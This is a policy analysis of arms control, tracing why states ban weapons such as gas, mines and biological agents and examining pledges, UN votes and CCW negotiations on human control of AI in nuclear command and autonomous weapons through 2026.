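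Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, explains the ban mainly by how little armies had to give up. The protocol still lets them use lasers for aiming, even if this accidentally blinds someone, and dazzlers that blind only temporarily, as US forces did in 2006 against drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints in Iraq. It also lets an army build a laser that kills but not one that permanently blinds, which Crootof finds morally bizarre but explainable. A ranking by value should therefore count only what a blinding laser adds to a dazzler, which is much less than what it could do by itself.

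Ordinary bullets can also substitute for expanding ones, but how well depends on the enemy. At The Hague in 1899, the British delegate Sir John Ardagh argued, in openly racist terms, that ordinary bullets would do for wars between "civilized" armies, whose wounded, he said, stopped fighting, but not for colonial wars. Britain's rivals supported the ban partly because they expected it to hurt Britain most. By 1907 the British government was worried enough about its reputation to accept the ban, though some of its officers still wanted the bullets.

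Britain had protected its colonial wars more successfully in 1868, when it insisted that the ban on exploding bullets bind the signatories only in wars with each other. All 19 signatories were European, so they gave up the weapon only in wars where it would also have been used against them.

### Gas and nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas, kill more civilians and do lasting damage to the environment. If states banned weapons according to how horrible they are, they would have banned nuclear weapons first. But nuclear weapons are also uniquely effective, and Scharre and Lamberth think this is why nuclear disarmament has failed.

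In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered whether nuclear weapons are legal. The United States told the court that states would never have adopted the detailed 1977 rules on warfare if they had thought the rules covered nuclear weapons. The court found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war, but could not decide whether it always would. A UN treaty banning the weapons completely has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

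Gas was much less useful to the armies that used it. The armies of the First World War fired 66 million gas shells, but gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead. It caused few deaths among troops who had protective gear. By the Second World War all the major powers had stocks of chemical weapons, some with tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas alone, but they hardly used them on the battlefield. British planners thought explosives would work better than gas against German troops landing on the beaches. They considered gas mainly for ports the enemy had already captured, where the dockworkers would have no masks.

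Gas still had some military value, because it forces soldiers into masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that for most states, the suffering gas causes and the risk of an enemy replying in kind outweigh this advantage. In the previous section's model, gas had a low V (the gain from having it) and a high D (the harm from a rival having it). Its use on a battlefield is also hard to hide, so retaliation would come quickly. These conditions help a ban on use hold.

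Gas is more useful against victims who can't retaliate in kind. Japan used small amounts of it against China, which had no chemical weapons, and Syria's government used it against its own people both before and after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Gas is also more effective against civilians and poorly equipped troops because they have little protection. The chemical weapons ban has therefore held best between strong states, which had the least use for gas against each other.

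### Submarines and bombers

At The Hague in 1899, Russia proposed a ban on submarines. Many delegates thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts, mainly for countries that could not afford large navies, but the conference still rejected the ban. A forecast based on military value would have done badly, because many delegates did not think the weapon they kept was very important, and none foresaw how important it would become.

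In both world wars, Germany first ordered its submarines to follow the rules on merchant ships and later let them attack without warning. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its stealth, which was its only real advantage, and it had no room for the crew of the ship it sank. Britain made the rules harder to follow by arming its merchant ships and telling them to ram surfaced submarines.

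Governments reaffirmed the rules on submarine warfare in 1930 and 1936, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Scharre and Lamberth think a complete ban might have lasted longer than rules on use. Submarines threatened Britain's naval supremacy, and Britain proposed a complete ban at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and other countries refused.

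Limits on bombing cities failed even though the bombing achieved little. German air raids on Britain in the First World War killed about 1,400 people and did minimal damage. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force after that war, claimed, apparently without evidence, that the effect of bombing on morale was twenty times its physical effect. But Scharre and Lamberth find no sign that British or German political leaders in the Second World War expected bombing to bring a quick surrender, and both governments at first tried to spare each other's cities.

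Britain and Germany's restraint in bombing each other's cities collapsed by accident. On August 24, 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler began the Blitz. Restraint on gas survived the same war, partly because it left less room for mistakes. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, which "no gas" avoids. Leaders could also keep gas in central stores, whereas bomber crews had to find the right target in the dark. A limit on a weapon can therefore fail even when the weapon has little military value.

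### How estimates of value change

In 1899 the Hague conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because the delegates expected more accurate airships soon. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft looked more promising. France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had accepted the first ban, did not ratify the second.

Britain changed its mind in the opposite direction. It had refused to ratify the first ban, at a time when Lord Wolseley, one of its most senior soldiers, wanted the armed forces to investigate dropping bombs from balloons. By 1907 it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy, and it supported renewing the ban. Better aircraft had raised V for the countries that led in building them, but for Britain they had mainly raised D. Evidence that a weapon works can lead one government to oppose a ban and another to support it.

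A weapon's military value also depends on whether a state has anyone to fight. Japanese armies used tens of thousands of guns in the 1590s, but after the Tokugawa shoguns ended the country's civil wars, they let production fall to a few hundred small guns every second year. The shoguns never formally outlawed guns, but for about 250 years Japan had no serious foreign threat and almost no internal one. Japan began to rearm soon after American warships arrived in 1853 with guns far heavier than anything on the Japanese coast. In England, Henry VIII restricted guns to the rich in 1523 but allowed them to every male aged 16 or older in 1543, when he went to war with France.

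Judgments about whether a ban worked can also change over time. No state ratified the detailed rules on air warfare that a commission of jurists drew up in 1923, and the bombing of the Second World War made them look futile. But governments kept referring to them, and in 1977 states formally agreed on rules for attacking targets on land from the air. An observer in 1945 would have called the attempt to regulate bombing a complete failure, but an observer today might call it a partial one.

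### Land mines and cluster munitions

Land mines and cluster munitions are the best evidence against the forecast, because armies had bought both in large numbers. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in the ground in 68 countries and were killing thousands of civilians. In 1995 the parties to the CCW, the UN convention on conventional weapons, discussed the problem, but only 14 states supported a ban. Because the parties decide by consensus, the new rules they agreed on the next year still allowed antipersonnel mines.

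A coalition of campaign groups and sympathetic governments then negotiated outside the CCW. In 1997, 122 states signed a treaty that bans antipersonnel mines completely, and by 2022 states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million of them. Many of the same groups later campaigned against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs, or bomblets, over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and can kill people years later. In the 1999 war over Kosovo, the United States and Britain reportedly dropped 380,000 bomblets, of which about 19,000 would have remained unexploded even at the official failure rate of 5 percent. In 2008, 94 states signed a treaty banning cluster munitions.

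The United States, Russia and China, which had invested heavily in both weapons, joined neither treaty. Crootof doubts that a ban should be called successful when the states that make or use the weapon stay out. The treaties had some effect on states that did not join. In 2014 the United States promised to stop using antipersonnel mines except on the Korean Peninsula, though it has since changed this policy more than once.

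It is less clear how much members of the mine ban gave up. Scharre and Lamberth say mines have clear military value, particularly for defending a border, but suspect that after the Cold War many governments felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway. Crootof calls the ban a possible exception to the rule that states keep effective weapons, but also cites an argument that mines had been losing military value. As early as 2014, Finland and Ukraine suggested that they might leave the treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. Mines had changed little since 1997, but the threat from Russia had grown, so a ban that had required little of these countries when they joined now required them to forgo weapons they wanted.

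### Whether stigma can restrain a useful weapon

Some political scientists think a weapon's reputation can restrain states even when the weapon would be useful. Richard Price traced the success of the chemical weapons ban to the much older prohibition on poison. In 1999 Nina Tannenwald argued that a "nuclear taboo" had helped keep the United States from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Fear of retaliation in kind can't explain why nuclear powers have held back against countries without nuclear weapons. Lamberth and Scharre accept the taboo as a rare case of a norm restraining states when the victim could not retaliate in kind, but they think it may be weakening.

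They consider unilateral restraint rare partly because of a study by James Morrow, who examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democracies were somewhat more likely to go on complying after an enemy had stopped, but Morrow still concluded that such restraint is rare. The nuclear taboo also concerns use. Even if Tannenwald is right, the taboo has not led any nuclear power to promise to give up its arsenal.

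Stigma can also work by making a weapon less valuable to its owner. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers caught with it. The blade still cut wood as well as before, but it had become dangerous to carry. The model could include this danger in A, the owner's expected losses, provided that one estimated the stigma before the negotiations.

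The strategist Colin Gray was much more pessimistic. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that arms control works only where states do not need it. Hostile rivals need limits but will not trust each other to keep them, while states with enough trust to reach an agreement were unlikely to fight anyway. If Gray is right, successful bans will cover weapons that hardly matter between the states that agree to them, however useful those weapons would be in a war.

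Gray's claim that agreements work only when nobody needs them is too strong. It is hard to reconcile with the restraint on gas in the Second World War, when the two sides were already trying to destroy each other, or with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up the entire class. But the treaty ended in 2019, after Russia had violated it and both countries had begun to worry about China's missiles, which it did not cover. Gray does seem to be right that agreements are hardest to keep when relations are worst.

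### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the most complete precedent for a weapon that governments believed they could not fully control. States banned their use in 1925, when few armed forces had them in significant numbers. In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up without waiting for any other country to do the same. He said they could have unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable consequences, including global epidemics.

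The United States also had a military reason to give up biological weapons. Crootof notes that it had concluded they were of limited effectiveness. According to Watts, gas and biological aerosols are expensive, act slowly, leave contamination and can drift back onto the troops who release them. An illness that takes days to develop will not stop an attack that is already under way. The United States could also threaten an enemy's cities with nuclear weapons, so it had little need for another means of mass killing. It therefore saw a low V and a high A, and it gave the weapon up without an agreement, as the model predicts.

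The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention went beyond the 1925 ban on use by prohibiting development, production and stockpiling, while allowing work with germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. It included no inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention while building its second generation of biological weapons, in a very large and highly secret program that continued into the 1990s. Scharre rates the convention as generally successful with some exceptions, and the count above follows that rating. But one of the exceptions was a superpower, and a rating based on the number of violators doesn't reflect how much that mattered.

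Biological weapons were as hard for the Soviet Union to control as for the United States, so the nature of the weapon can't explain why the United States gave them up and the Soviet Union didn't. Soviet leaders may have seen military uses that American planners had dismissed. They may also have doubted that the United States had stopped, or wanted to be the only side with such weapons.

Without inspections, all of these motives were more dangerous. Under the discounting used in the previous section, a cheater that expects to go undetected for twenty years gives its rival's eventual response only about 12 percent of its full weight, so even a small expected gain could make cheating worthwhile.

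The American judgment that biological weapons had little military value may have been correct for the United States, which had nuclear weapons and other ways of fighting. But it was wrong for about twenty years as a forecast of what the Soviet Union would do.

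## Nuclear launch and major attacks: decisions leaders pledge to leave to humans

If states first give up the capabilities they want least, machines that decide by themselves to launch nuclear weapons should be among the first they give up. A leader would gain very little by handing over this decision. An American president warned of incoming missiles might have only about ten minutes to respond, but people can act within that time. The leader would also lose authority. In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and automating the order would in practice pass some of that power to the engineers who built the machine and the officers who maintained it.

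The greatest risk of automating these decisions is starting a war by accident. In September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

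An AI system might learn to make such judgments, but *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that training data for nuclear command systems is scarce, so a system that does well in simulations may still fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the data, possibly without anyone noticing until it was too late. In the earlier model's terms, V is small and A is enormous, so each state should abstain whatever its rival does.

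### Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation

The Soviet Union nevertheless automated part of the process. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to ensure Soviet retaliation even if an American first strike killed the country's leaders. The journalist David Hoffman describes how it worked in *The Dead Hand* (2009). In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on. It then checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for loss of contact with the leadership. If it detected both, the decision to retaliate fell to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

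Perimeter was valuable as insurance. From 1983 the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners feared that these could hit Moscow within about ten minutes. A leader who expects to lose the ability to retaliate has a reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Suppose the leader thinks a warning is real with probability p. Waiting costs L if the attack is real, and launching costs W if it is not. Launching looks better when

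p × L > (1 − p) × W

If L and W are equal, the leader launches on any warning that is more likely true than false. If a backup like Perimeter cuts L to a ninth of W, the leader waits unless the warning is more than 90 percent likely to be true. These numbers are invented, but Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, defended it on much the same grounds. Automating the preparations for retaliation could make accidental war less likely, because leaders would no longer have to hurry.

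Even so, the Soviet Union kept people in Perimeter's bunker. According to Hoffman, the system's designers considered a fully automatic version, but the country did not adopt it. Other nuclear powers prepared to retaliate after losing their leadership without relying on automation. From 1961 to 1990, the United States always had an aircraft in the air with a general on board who could take over if the command posts on the ground were destroyed. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, to be kept in a safe and opened if an attack has destroyed the government. These letters serve much the same purpose as Perimeter, as long as the submarine survives.

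A state with a small or vulnerable arsenal may see more value in automation. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. This could mean a standing order to officers rather than a machine, but the purpose is the same as Perimeter's.

Faster weapons could also raise the value of automation for a large nuclear power. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new missiles were leaving presidents too little time to decide, and that the United States should consider an automated response based on AI. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, strongly supported military AI but said nuclear command was the one area where he would hold back. Automating the launch decision therefore ranks very low for most nuclear powers today, though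 not necessarily for all of them or in the future.

### What the leaders promised

The United States, Britain and France all made promises about human control of nuclear weapons in 2022. In its Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain promised in its policy on military AI to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. In a joint paper for that summer's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three countries committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Taken literally, the word "informing" requires people to take part in assessing a warning as well as in deciding how to respond.

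Two years later Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, called the three allies' position a "clear and strong commitment" and said that the United States would welcome similar statements from China and Russia, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. China agreed to a narrower statement. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers the decision itself but not the information behind it. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) later quoted these words.

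None of these promises seems to have required a government to change its plans. France and Britain described theirs as long-standing policy, and a promise to continue an existing policy lacks what Downs and colleagues call depth. The promises also need little verification, because a state that expects automated launch to do it more harm than good has nothing to gain by cheating.

The promises might not rule out Perimeter, since its officers made the final decision. It also followed fixed rules, so it would not count as AI under Mennesson and Harjani's definition, which covers only systems that learn from large datasets. A fully automatic system of simple sensors and switches could be as dangerous as one that uses AI and still fall outside a promise about AI.

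### The understanding between Trump and Xi

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed the results of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but the list contained no promise about military uses of AI.

After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AsiaOne reported. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

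These are different promises. If people had to take part in every military decision, both countries would have to give up autonomous weapons, and the United States had just helped block treaty negotiations on those in Geneva. Bessent's narrower version, about major actions, is therefore more plausible. Either country would give up about as little as under the nuclear pledge, since hardly any general wants software to start an invasion. But how much the promise would rule out depends on what counts as "major". Sinking a warship probably does, shooting down a swarm of drones probably does not, and switching off a city's electricity could be classed either way. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI, as one would expect if neither side had to give anything up.

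China's official account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This was a proposal about AI in general. Xinhua reports no agreement on military decisions, so Bessent's description comes from one side only.

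### Nuclear powers vote against human control

If states lose nothing by keeping the launch decision human, a UN resolution in favor of it should have passed easily, with the support of the nuclear powers. In October 2025, Mexico and five other countries, including Austria and Kazakhstan, submitted a draft resolution, the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Mexico had been consulting other governments since July. It told the committee that the text would create no new process and cost the UN nothing, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

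On December 1, 2025, the General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23, with 118 states in favor, 9 against and 44 abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the nine opponents:

- six states with nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States
- three without: Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic

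China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. Four of the nine (Britain, China, France and the United States) had already promised to keep people in control.

Mennesson and Harjani summarize the governments' stated reasons. Britain, France and the United States said they could not support a text that ignored the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command and control. Russia thought it was too early for the General Assembly to take up the subject and wanted the nuclear states to discuss it among themselves first. China's reasoning was similar to the other nuclear powers', but it only abstained.

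Pakistan objected instead that the text overlooked risks outside the command systems and differences in how nuclear states manage and disclose information about these systems. India had told the First Committee that human judgment and oversight are essential in military uses of AI. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (Patil and Rawat, 2026) sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, so India probably did not abstain out of a wish to automate launches. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, which would make it awkward for it to support rules on how to command them.

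The resolution's wording explains part of the opposition. Biden and Xi had spoken only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the whole of nuclear command, control and communications, including warning and planning systems. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that these systems would stay under human control and would not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Some supporters read the demand broadly. Zimbabwe (2025), for instance, explained its vote as a call for "total and uncompromised human control". A government could easily be willing to promise that AI will never order a launch but still hesitate to accept a demand this broad.

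### What nuclear forces want from AI

Patil and Rawat reproduce a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, of how American, Chinese and Russian sources discuss AI for nuclear forces:

| Function | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Better warning and assessment of attacks | Better strategic early warning | Faster detection of threats, prediction of damage |
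| Command and control | More resilient systems, support for planning and decisions | Command and decision-making as major areas for AI | Support for daily decisions and combat management, planning of retaliation |
| Targeting | Better targeting | Better targeting and missile guidance | Recognition of targets by radar |

The comparison is based on how these sources describe the uses of AI rather than on how governments vote, so it avoids the circular reasoning of inferring value from negotiations. It shows that the three countries see uses for AI in almost every part of the process leading up to a launch. It doesn't show how much of this AI they have installed.

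Some of these uses could make nuclear war less likely. Software that could tell sunlight on a cloud from a missile's exhaust would have prevented Petrov's false alarm. AI can therefore reduce the risk of accidental war by checking the warnings that people act on, even though letting it make the launch decision can increase that risk. A ranking should list these uses separately instead of grouping them as "AI in nuclear command", with automated launch at the bottom and AI for warning, planning and communication much higher.

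Two states without nuclear weapons also wanted the text to say more about AI's benefits. Switzerland voted in favor but said the resolution could have better highlighted how AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. Its position may partly reflect that of the United States, whose nuclear protection it relies on. Switzerland has no such alliance, so its criticism suggests that the three Western nuclear powers' objection was more than an excuse.

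### Did they object to the content or to the forum?

The nuclear powers may have cared less about what the resolution required than about who was asking. Russia more or less said so, and the American record points the same way. The United States told the First Committee that nuclear disarmament did not lack conferences, working groups or joint statements. It also voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, which it said could lead to a "global governance regime" for the technology. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) notes that it had voted for a similar text a year earlier. The change of president between the two votes probably explains the reversal better than any change in AI's military value.

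The events in Shenzhen also fit this reading. By Bessent's account, Trump agreed with Xi at their meeting on human involvement in military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) appeared the same day. The Trump administration was apparently willing to agree with one rival on a principle it would not accept from 118 states at the UN, and a vague understanding also commits it to less.

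Dislike of the General Assembly explains the French and British votes less well. On the same day, neither country opposed or abstained on the companion resolution on military AI. They accepted the Assembly discussing that subject, but may have objected to it discussing nuclear weapons. The nuclear resolution opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and its demands apply "pending" that elimination.

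The voting figures also suggest that attitudes to nuclear disarmament mattered a great deal. A resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons received 119 votes in favour that day, and the AI resolution received 118. But 45 states voted against the treaty resolution and 12 abstained, whereas 9 voted against the AI resolution and 44 abstained. Japan opposed the first and abstained on the second. If many other US allies did the same, the AI resolution split the Assembly much as nuclear disarmament already had, though most states on the nuclear powers' side objected less strongly.

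Fear of outside scrutiny probably played a smaller part, at least for this text. The resolution provided for no inspections, and it asked nuclear states to inform others about their policies only voluntarily and without harming their national security. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious and that the nuclear powers still would not support it. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct, and Patil and Rawat suspect that they were avoiding future commitments. On either account, they were protecting option value in AI for nuclear command generally, rather than in automated launch.

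The forum can't be Russia's only objection, however, because the American invitation of 2024 gave it a chance to make the promise outside the General Assembly, as China did with Biden that November. The resolution mentions pledges by China, the United States, France and Britain, but none by Russia. Russia may want to avoid questions about Perimeter, which the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 was still in service. Or it may have seen no reason to accept an American proposal during the war in Ukraine.

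The votes are therefore poor evidence of how much any state values giving AI the launch decision. In the objections that Mennesson and Harjani report, no state defended letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The states were voting on a text that combined a restriction they could easily accept with a broader demand about systems they value, in a forum that several of them distrust. The Assembly also put the subject on its provisional agenda for autumn 2026. Mennesson and Harjani consider this continuing discussion the resolution's main achievement, and the nuclear powers could not prevent it by voting no.

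### A human decision based on a machine's advice

Ranking the launch decision separately from warning and planning assumes that a state can leave the decision to humans while automating the other two. That division is easy to specify but harder to maintain in a crisis, when a president might have ten minutes to choose among options that one AI system had prepared, in response to an attack that another had detected. The president would still give the order, but the AI systems would have made most of the judgments behind it.

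Mennesson and Harjani warn that people under pressure may rely too heavily on AI because its recommendations can seem more objective than a colleague's. Petrov doubted his satellites partly because the system was new. An officer would find it much harder to overrule software that had been right for ten years, even if it had never been tested in a real attack. Faster analysis also doesn't guarantee more time to think, because commanders may come to expect faster decisions.

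The promise that requires states to give up nothing therefore leaves much of the danger in place. Switzerland complained that the resolution did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. A rule could require officers to confirm every alert with a second source that uses no AI before anyone advises the president to launch. This would give the word "informing" in the 2022 pledge a concrete meaning, but it would take time, and saving time is one of the main reasons armed forces want AI in these systems.

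## Autonomous weapons: why the major military powers refuse a ban

Autonomous weapons should rank well above automated nuclear launch in military value, because many generals want a drone that can finish an attack after losing contact with its pilot, while few want a machine that can start a nuclear war. The states that build autonomous weapons will therefore probably resist a ban. The ranking has to be based on what the weapons do in war, since it would be circular to infer their value from states' refusal to ban them. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine.

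### What autonomy adds in a war

Most small attack drones in Ukraine have depended on a radio link to a pilot. A jammer near the target can cut that link in the last few hundred meters, when the drone is flying low and its signal is weak. In 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian jamming.

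Software can steer the drone over this last stretch, toward a target the pilot marked on the screen before the link failed. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs almost seven drones per hit without the software and between one and two with it. At those rates, the software is worth buying unless it makes each drone about five times as expensive.

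These figures don't measure the value of a fully autonomous weapon, because a person still picked the target. Both armies also get around jamming with drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, which can't be jammed and keeps the pilot in control to the end. But the cable can snag and limits the drone's range, so it is little use for attacks deep in enemy territory. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Its security service later said that when drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along planned routes. American officials estimated that the raid hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about half of them. Pilots flew many of the drones by remote control, so it is unclear how much of the damage AI made possible.

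Speed matters most in defense. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys at Ukraine, according to the Ukrainian air force. If a person must approve every shot against such an attack, some drones will get through while that person is deciding. Navies accepted this argument long ago. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find and shoot at incoming missiles without a person approving each one.

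Autonomy also lets a few people control many drones. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a Ukrainian unit that had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually to coordinate three drones that timed their own strikes. Three people ran an operation that would otherwise have needed nine, and a person still authorized the attack. For a country short of soldiers, needing fewer operators may matter more than better aim.

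Remote control already provides much of the last benefit, fewer soldiers at risk. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian troops using only drones and ground robots, which people were steering from a distance. Autonomy also lets militaries send such machines where no radio signal can reach.

When governments met in November 2026, drones able to strike independently had appeared in conflict zones in select instances but not widely, according to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A ban would therefore take away, in part, the option to use such weapons later. In the earlier model, V is high for steering and missile defense, and probably rising for target selection. A, the expected cost of accidents, is harder to estimate because few armies have used such weapons near their own troops.

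### Twelve years of talks

The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They held three informal meetings of experts, then in 2016 set up a formal expert group that has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Progress was slow. At one session that ran until 3 a.m., Russia and the United States objected even to references to human control, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will.

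In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on a text that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. The number of states that supported using the text as a basis for negotiations grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group agreed on its final report in early September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down".

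Governments gave their views of it a week later, at a meeting to prepare for the review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, shows that all sides valued the result. For the first time, the group had agreed on a description of the weapons and on the need for "control and human judgment" in using them. But Brazil complained that the group had removed every reference to reliability, predictability and traceability, and had weakened the language on prohibitions. Austria said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. France was more positive and thought the text still contained clear prohibitions.

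Russia also spoke in favor of human control at this meeting, but said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise it. This is a common way to agree to a principle while giving up little. If a government sets its own standard, a general who programs a drone one day and lets it find and attack targets by itself the next may count as being in control.

### The Seventh Review Conference

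The review conference, which the 128 parties to the CCW hold about every five years, met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. There were two proposals for a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to lead the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

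The most detailed account of the week comes from Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Russia held up the agenda on Monday, but a clear majority backed the 2028 proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the faster one. By Thursday evening, all the important parts of the text were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on, because of objections. One alternative to negotiating was to "consider and formulate." Another sentence would have made clarifying or codifying existing law the protocol's main purpose, with new rules only where necessary.

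On Friday afternoon the delegates considered a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed able to explain the term, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols. Supporters of a treaty then gave up on a protocol and offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Around 2 a.m. on Saturday they offered to drop the question of whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by 3:30. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

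The change looks different beside the group's earlier mandates, two of which United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025) reproduce:

| Date | What the expert group was to do |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Elaborate possible measures |
| November 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" |
| October 2026 (Schialer's proposal) | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
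| November 21, 2026, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| November 21, 2026 (adopted) | Elaborate an instrument by 2028 |

The word "elaborate" therefore came from the 2021 mandate. The group's task has become more ambitious each time, from elaborating measures to elaborating elements and now a whole instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but allowed that one could see the glass as half empty, ABC News reported. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026) that the conference's president said the work ahead would clarify which weapons should be prohibited under the law of war and which could be regulated. So prohibitions may be discussed again, even though the wording on them has been removed. But Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaign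 groups, is right that nothing in the decision leads clearly to a binding treaty, and any party can block one in 2028 as Russia did in 2026.

Accounts differ on how much of this was Russia's doing. Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), diplomats quoted in the Guardian accused Russia of deliberately using up time from the first day, but said that American delegates were looking for wording everyone could accept. Because Russia was doing the blocking, the United States could stay polite even though it had proposed taking five years and remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

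### What the objecting governments say

Russia openly values these weapons. In its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), it said that they could be much more effective than human operators and make fewer mistakes. It opposed "artificial prohibitions" on developing or using them, as well as deadlines for the talks. In September 2026, it told the preparatory meeting that it still saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions. Russia has also praised the expert group for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' "legitimate defence interests".

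The American statement to the preparatory meeting was more careful. The United States said that experts still had to work out how existing law applies to these weapons, and when a state should review a system again after modifying it. It asked for a multi-year mandate, with more meeting days and smaller groups for technical questions. It also suggested that states voluntarily describe how they follow the law. The statement leaves room for an agreement, but it would not require the Pentagon to cancel any program.

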